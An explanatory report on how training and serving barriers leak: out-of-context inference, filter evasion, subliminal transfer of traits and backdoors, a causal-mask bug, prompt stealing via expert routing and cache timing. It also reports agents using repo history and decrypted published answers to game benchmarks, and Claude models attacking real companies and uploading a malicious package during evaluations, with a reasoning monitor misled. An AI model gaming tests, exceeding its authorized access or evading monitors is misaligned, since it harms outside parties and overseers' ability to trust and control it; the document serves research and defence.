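A filter that deletes every statement of a fact may leave evidence for it in other documents. A model that inferred the fact by combining that evidence would be doing proxy inference during training, and making the filter better at detecting statements of the fact would not prevent this. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether language models can make such inferences.

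The researchers gave five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, labels such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between the labelled city and a known one. One distance places the labelled city on a circle around the known city, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third shows which is right. No single statement identified the city, all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added noise so that the model could not look up a memorized distance.

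When asked what City 50337 was, the fine-tuned models named the right city 56% of the time. When asked which food people eat there, with foods from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the right answer a probability of 57%. The models answered without any of the statements in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 essentially failed even with up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, so the inference apparently took place during fine-tuning.

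Other tasks gave mixed results. Models trained on single coin flips learned something about how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell, with 90% confidence, whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. GPT-3.5's probabilities distinguished two such coins correctly in 22 of 24 cases, and GPT-4's did so in all 8. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write down the function if it was simple, such as x + 14, but struggled if it both multiplied and added. When the data mixed two functions without naming either, the models did poorly, though better than the baseline.

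According to *Connecting the Dots* (2024), models were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge from clues, because that would require much more complex inferences. The paper's training data also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because it contained only clues, all with the same label. The models already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, so they only had to connect a new label to a known fact, whereas a model trained without virology would have to work out facts it had never seen.

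However, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers compared them on. Its average error in predicting distances was about 180 kilometres, compared with about 280 for GPT-3.5. Models have improved greatly since, so the 56% figure is a poor guide to what a current model could do.

Later work has mostly extended the finding to other hidden facts instead of repeating the city test. According to *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models trained to choose the riskier of two options could report that they were risk-seeking, although no training example described them that way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists further cases in which models trained to write insecure code said that their code was insecure, and a model trained to give 19th-century names for birds began to behave in general as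 if it lived in that century. These models inferred patterns from their training examples, a much simpler task than reconstructing a scientific method from scattered papers.

### Completing texts that a filter removed

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and collected 151,598 passages of 50 tokens that it had memorized. Given the first half of such a passage, the model wrote the second half word for word. They then deleted the passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them, which at first seems to be a stronger kind of reconstruction.

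This happened because the filter had deleted only exact copies. For each remaining passage that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found near-duplicates in the training data that the filter had missed because of small differences. When they also deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. Many of the passages that still remained were patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. They found no case of a model creatively reconstructing a deleted text.

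A person who knows the filter's rule can get around it. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a newspaper article, and made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each. One method replaced every second token with a random one, so no two consecutive tokens survived in any copy, but different copies kept different tokens. After fine-tuning on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete the original word for word. Randomly switching letters between capitals and lower case also worked, because it changes how the text splits into tokens. Larger models generally did better with both methods.

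In these experiments, the training data still contained the information in a form that the filter did not recognize. The results therefore show that the filter leaked, but provide little evidence about whether models can infer information missing from their training data. An audit that searches the training data for exact matches can fail to find a document that the model can recite.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

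Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, and filtering that text by subject may do nothing to stop traits from passing between models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards every reply that contains anything except numbers. The researchers then train a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. After training, the student names the cat more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

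A smaller version uses networks that recognize handwritten digits. As *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains, the teacher has extra outputs that are not used in its training. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to copy those extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's answers, yet it learns something about recognizing digits.

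Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this is possible. The idea can be shown for one small step. Let the teacher and the student start from the same weights, and let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For any input, let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. One step of gradient descent toward the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η, moves the student's weights by

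ηJᵀJΔ

To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply it by Δ:

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, whatever the input. If the step Δ reduced the teacher's loss on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step also reduces that loss or leaves it unchanged.

For example, take a model with two weights, both starting at 0, whose output on a noise image is w₁ + 2w₂. Learning the trait has moved the teacher's w₁ to 1, so the teacher's output on the noise is 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the student's first step moves its weights to 0.1 and 0.2. The student's w₁ is now a tenth of the way to the teacher's without any information about the trait, although its w₂ has moved as well.

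The argument applies only near the common starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the argument guarantees the direction of the student's first step but not of later ones, and that a teacher that has moved far from the start may be harder to follow. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) makes the same point about multi-step training. If the student starts from different weights, its J also differs, and the product can be negative.

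Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points, but a larger experiment has since found some. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, on number lists from teachers that favoured a particular animal. They trained control students on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and by how many percentage points it typically exceeded its own control in those cases.

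| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger but isn't necessary. The effect may occur without one partly because some of the signal is simple. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then generated new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In larger chat models, however, earlier researchers had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers removed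 most of the effect.

Researchers also disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In one series of experiments, students trained under Qwen's standard instructions mentioned wolves in up to 50% of their answers about animals, compared with 9% before training. Without those instructions in the prompt, the figure was about 13%. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that it is an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. However, some of their strongest transfers between models came after training long enough to damage the student's general ability.

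In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation of what the student learns. The teacher's instruction shifts its hidden states in one main direction, and training shifts the student in nearly the same direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher while it was writing numbers, the students no longer acquired the preference. The direction taken from an OLMo model made Qwen's numbers harder to predict instead of easier, which is consistent with the weak transfer between model families.

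Subliminal learning is proxy inference, in the sense used for other barriers. The numbers depend on the teacher's preference, so they contain information about it, and a filter that looks for the word "cat" does not remove that information. A student model can use it if its weights are similar to the teacher's, though a person reading the numbers could hardly do so.

These experiments involve little information. Picking one animal out of 32 takes five bits, while a virology textbook contains millions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that other researchers have also transferred backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger) and some capabilities, such as predicting the outputs of a random network. A developer who wants to keep a subject out of a model should still avoid training the model on the output of a copy that knows the subject. Starting from fresh weights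 seems to help. Rathi and Radford cite an experiment that trained a new model from scratch on the outputs of an unlearned one, and the new model performed like one trained only on harmless data.

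## Audits and incidents in released systems

### Testing the causal barrier in code

A released model is also a program, and a mistake in the program can open a barrier that the design keeps closed. For the causal barrier, Kim and colleagues, who found the fault in Zamba2, propose a test that anyone who can run the model can carry out. It checks a property they call prefix invariance. If two texts x and x′ agree up to position t, the model must compute the same hidden state at position t in every layer ℓ:

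h_ℓ(x)[t] = h_ℓ(x′)[t]

The test takes two runs. The tester makes a random sequence of tokens, copies it and changes only the last token of the copy. Both sequences go through the model with the key-value cache switched off, so that the second run can't reuse numbers from the first. At each layer the program then computes

Δ_ℓ = max |h_ℓ(x)[t] − h_ℓ(x′)[t]|

where the maximum is over all positions except the last, at which the two runs should differ. If every Δ is zero, the test has found no leak. Otherwise, the first layer with a nonzero Δ is the one where the later token got through. For a model with 135 million parameters, the whole scan took at most half a second on an ordinary processor.

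This tests noninterference directly, with the last token as the secret. Like Russinovich's tests of the span veto, it can require exact equality, because correct code does the same arithmetic on the earlier positions in both runs.

Kim and colleagues planted 192 faults in eight released models, using eight kinds of fault at three depths in each model. Their test traced every fault to the right layer. Inspecting the attention masks, which they describe as the usual way to check, found none. This result is weak evidence of how often inspection misses real mistakes, because the researchers planted all the faults in the layers' outputs, where a mask cannot show them. But mask inspection is impossible in two of the eight models, which have no attention mask.

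The researchers also compared other checks on 96 of these faults. A check of the model's final output alone detected all 96 but could not locate any. Another check shuffles the later words and measures whether the loss on earlier words changes. It missed 25 faults, mostly because a leak that reaches back by one token affects only the position next to the shuffled part, which is not scored. A method based on gradients did as well as the new test but needs more computation.

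### One mistake in two released models

Zamba2 and Nemotron-H contain recurrent layers that process a text in chunks, of 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H, and hand a running state from each chunk to the next. Let Sⱼ be what chunk j contributes to the state, and Dᵢⱼ the share of it that survives until chunk i, which is zero if j comes after i. The state for chunk i should be a sum over the earlier chunks:

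Σⱼ Dᵢⱼ Sⱼ

The faulty code sums over i instead, which gives Sⱼ · Σᵢ Dᵢⱼ. The surviving shares depend on the text between the two chunks, so this sum includes information from later text. The first chunk always starts from a state of zero, so nothing can leak into it.

The fault therefore does not show up in any text that fits into one chunk. In Nemotron-H, the largest difference was exactly zero for sequences of 64, 127 and 128 tokens and 0.74 for a sequence of 192. In Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 altered the output scores from position 256 onward. When Kim and colleagues corrected the faulty lines, the differences fell to exactly zero in both models.

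Kim and colleagues predicted the fault in Nemotron-H before running the model. Six model files in a widely used software library contain this kind of recurrence, and two of them sum over the wrong index. The faulty lines are identical in both files, down to the spacing, so this looks like one mistake that somebody copied. They therefore treat it as proof that released models can have such faults, but do not estimate how many do. They examined only about 20 models, chosen for variety.

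All machines without a graphics processor run the faulty code because they lack the optional GPU routines. A commercial server would probably use those faster routines, which the researchers could not get to run. An evaluation of Zamba2 on a laptop may therefore be affected by a leak that does not occur on a server.

### Clean results that meant nothing

Kim and colleagues almost missed the fault in Zamba2. Their first survey used sequences of only 48 tokens, which is much shorter than one chunk, and the fault cannot appear at that length.

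Three models from the Falcon-H1 family also showed no difference at any layer. But when the researchers planted 24 faults in these models as a control, the test found none, because the models, as loaded on the researchers' machine, produced the same output whatever the input. Such a model passes every test of this kind. Kim and colleagues now accept a clean result only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model, and if the sequence is longer than the model's chunks and attention windows. Some of their clean results remain provisional by this standard because the planted faults had no effect on certain architectures.

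The researchers also had to rule out false alarms. Two more models, Granite and Jamba, showed differences of about 0.00001. If information gets through, a larger change at the later position should have a larger effect on the earlier ones. When they made the change 10,000 times larger, the effect in Zamba2 grew about 300-fold. In Granite and Jamba it never rose above rounding error, so they dropped both models from their findings.

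### Reading another user's prompt through expert routing

A server usually processes requests from several users in one batch. In most models, the requests in a batch do not affect each other's results, apart from rounding differences. But expert-choice routing, which lets later tokens affect earlier ones, also makes one user's tokens compete with another's. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this competition can be used to recover another user's message.

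Each expert has a fixed number of places for the whole batch. With 32 sequences of 40 tokens, eight experts and an average of one expert per token, that number is 160.

Suppose the attacker knows the beginning of the victim's message and guesses the next character. The attacker submits the known beginning with the guess attached, along with other text that fills one expert until a single place is left. If the guess is wrong, the attacker's token and the victim's have different scores, and the order of the batch makes no difference. If the guess is right, the two tokens tie, and the program gives the place to whichever comes first. The attacker sends the batch twice, reversing the order the second time. If the attacker's own output changes, the guess was right.

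Yona and colleagues completely recovered 996 of 1,000 messages, using up to about 100 requests per character on average. Each message was a single common English word, spelled out letter by letter. The model was the first two layers of Mixtral, an open-weight model. The researchers had switched it to expert-choice routing and rounded the router's numbers to make ties more likely.

The attack assumes that the attacker has a copy of the model's weights, controls the order of the batch, and can repeatedly have the victim's message processed alongside the attacker's text. It also becomes much harder in larger models, because the attacker has to work out which experts processed the guessed token to interpret an output. With eight experts in each of two layers there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible combinations, but with 32 layers there are 2²⁵⁶. Yona and colleagues call the attack infeasible against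 real systems at present. Confirming a guess at the whole message is far easier and takes two requests. Yona and colleagues advise designers to keep different users' tokens from competing, which would prevent the leak, and suggest random changes to the batch order or the experts' capacity to disrupt the attack.

### Shared caches and response times

Caches are a more practical concern, because commercial services use them. Many prompts start with the same text, such as an application's standing instructions. A server can keep the keys and values for that text and reuse them when another request starts the same way. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains that servers identify the stored entries by their tokens alone. They divide a prompt into blocks and give block j the label

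hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens in block j)

where H is a function that turns its input into a short code. Two prompts share labels up to the first block in which they differ, regardless of who sent them.

Reusing a cache entry makes the model's answer arrive sooner but should not change its content, so the content reveals nothing about earlier prompts. If a customer sends a guess at somebody else's text and gets an unusually fast response, somebody has probably sent that text recently. Response time is therefore a covert channel in Lampson's sense.

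In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues tested whether response times at 17 commercial providers could reveal that another account had sent a similar prompt (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95%. The researchers compared 250 of the second account's response times with 250 for entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as a detection only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests.

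Timing tests revealed caching at eight providers. At seven of these, including OpenAI, all customers shared a cache. At OpenAI, this applied to a model that turns text into vectors for search. OpenAI's chat model shared a cache only within each customer organization, as the documentation stated. The timings also showed that the vector model reads text only from left to right, which OpenAI had not disclosed, because only a model with that design can reuse the start of a prompt when the ending differs.

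The count of eight providers is a minimum, because the timing test can miss a cache. It found no difference for DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek reported in its responses that it had used cached tokens. DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Confirming that somebody sent a particular text reveals much less than reading an unknown prompt. Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time but failed, because they could not reliably detect a single additional cached token and one wrong token makes all later guesses miss. Repeating a measurement didn't help, because the attacker's first attempt puts the guess into the cache. They think an attack might be easier if the attacker knows the prompt's template and has to guess only a few private details.

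The researchers told the providers about the results in October 2024. To their knowledge, at least five made changes, such as separating the caches of different organizations.

### Caches since the 2024 audit

Separate caches protect customers only if the provider can tell the customers apart. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards its users' requests to many AI companies, normally under its own account. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested three providers in November and December 2025, both directly and through OpenRouter. With direct access, no account could detect another account's prompts at any of the three.

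Cache sharing between users reappeared when requests went through OpenRouter. Groq reported cached text in every measured case where a different user had already sent the beginning of the prompt. At Fireworks, response times revealed the sharing. OpenAI reported cache hits for only 4.8% of requests, but the prompts were random letters, so there should have been none if the caches were separate. The sharing disappeared at all three providers when users supplied their own provider keys to OpenRouter. Fahey tested only one model from each provider. OpenRouter acknowledged his report, but he did not hear back after giving its team access to his code. *KeyPooling* (2026) describes the same loss of customer identity in relay services and argues that auditors must test the exact route a request takes.

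As of November 2026, Anthropic's documentation states that organizations never share caches. On Anthropic's own service, workspaces within an organization also have separate caches, but on Google Cloud and Amazon Bedrock, caches are separated only by organization. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Where the Savings Go*, report that commercial services now generally limit caches to an organization, workspace or account. A service can do this by adding a secret value for each customer to the label of the first block. Every later label depends on the first, so two customers' entries never match.

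With this protection, the server can't reuse its work on text that different customers have in common. Some researchers have proposed keeping a common cache and delaying the fast responses until they look like slow ones, but Sun and Xiao show that an attacker can still detect cached text. The server starts the next request in the queue as soon as it finishes one, so when a request skips work, everything behind it finishes earlier. On an idle test server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore submit a guess at the text and time their own requests queued behind it, without timing the response to the guess itself.

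Sun and Xiao measured an attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of the same answer when it is not. It is 0 for guessing and 1 for always being right. For texts of 256 tokens or more, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98, even with the server at up to half its capacity. Random delays would have to average 9 to 16 times the time that caching saves to bring the advantage down to 0.1. For a saving of 69 milliseconds, that means delaying every response by 0.6 to 1.1 seconds on average.

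They also prove a limit that no cleverer method of hiding can avoid. Let ε be the largest advantage that the system allows any customer within the usual limits on requests, and let k be the number of other customers who have sent a text. Caching that text can then improve a customer's average waiting time by at most

R · k · ε

where R is the longest wait the service permits. If R is 10 seconds, k is 5 and ε is 0.001, the gain is at most 0.05 seconds. With ε = 0, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider can keep the saving. The reason is simple. A customer who benefits from a stranger's cached text must see some difference, and that difference reveals that the text was there. Sun and Xiao therefore recommend separate caches for groups that need isolation from each other. They measured their own servers and no commercial service, so the sizes of the effects could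 differ in practice.

Heavy traffic can weaken the older form of the attack, which times the response to the guess itself. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the average timing gap between cached and uncached responses on a working server, in units of their typical spread. The gap was 0.78 under ordinary traffic and 0.21 after he added two simulated users. Adding six more made no clear difference. Tests on a quiet server can therefore overstate the risk from this attack. But Abu Bakar does not regard traffic as a defence, Sun and Xiao's method still worked on a server at half capacity, and an attacker can wait until traffic is light.

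### Answers within reach of the test-taker

Developers also rely on barriers when they test AI agents. A coding test may take a bug that programmers have already fixed and give the agent the project as it stood before the fix. If the copy includes the project's full history, it also contains the fix. In September 2025, researchers at Meta reported that several coding agents had used the project history to look up later changes on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bugs. The benchmark's maintainers responded by removing the later history from the test copies.

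Tests that give an agent access to the web have a similar weakness, because the answers may be online. In March 2026, Anthropic described a case involving BrowseComp, a set of difficult search questions from OpenAI. On a few questions, Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that it was taking a benchmark, identified which one, and found and decrypted the published answers. Encryption had kept the answers out of ordinary search results, but the decryption key was also public.

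### Sealed environments that were open

In other tests, the models could reach the computers of organizations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. The statement in the prompt was therefore the only barrier. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of Anthropic's released versions.

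In one exercise, the fictional company had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and attacked the real company instead. It got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to go further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

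In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company also revised its July explanation, which had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because the models had apparently mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. It now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

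Much of the evidence for the new view comes from experiments with the transcript of Mythos 5. Researchers restarted the model at various points and edited what it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to judge that the evidence came from a real system. The model could therefore extract the information that the barrier was open, but its actions hardly depended on it. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning" and uses "recklessness" for the models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a task.

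By contrast, Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

### What incidents reveal about frequency

One incident proves that a failure is possible, but it is poor evidence of how often the failure happens or even of what the same model would do next time. The internal research model stopped by itself, and in July this seemed to show that newer models behave better. But when researchers restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs.

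Counting incidents does not give a reliable rate either. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six that harmed outside organizations, or about one in 23,500. But the total includes every run in which Claude could have had internet access, even if the exercise gave it no reason to look there. The search also missed a group of runs that included the one from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. The organizations would not have supplied a better count, because the two that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions.

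Incidents that look alike can also involve different failures. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the internet, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given it access. A combined count of "escapes" would mix cases where a barrier was broken, where one was missing, and where nobody had intended to build one.

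Controlled experiments can measure how often models act harmfully, but only under artificial conditions. In a simulated copy of the PyPI exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their rate may be different in real systems.

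Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day it found the first suspicious runs. It has since tightened the security of its test environments, set requirements for outside partners and expanded its monitoring. It has also given METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and its staff for an investigation. The company believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

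It also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably detected this kind of behaviour. Another set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had written so often that its environment was simulated that the monitor treated this as true and classified the activity as causing no real harm.
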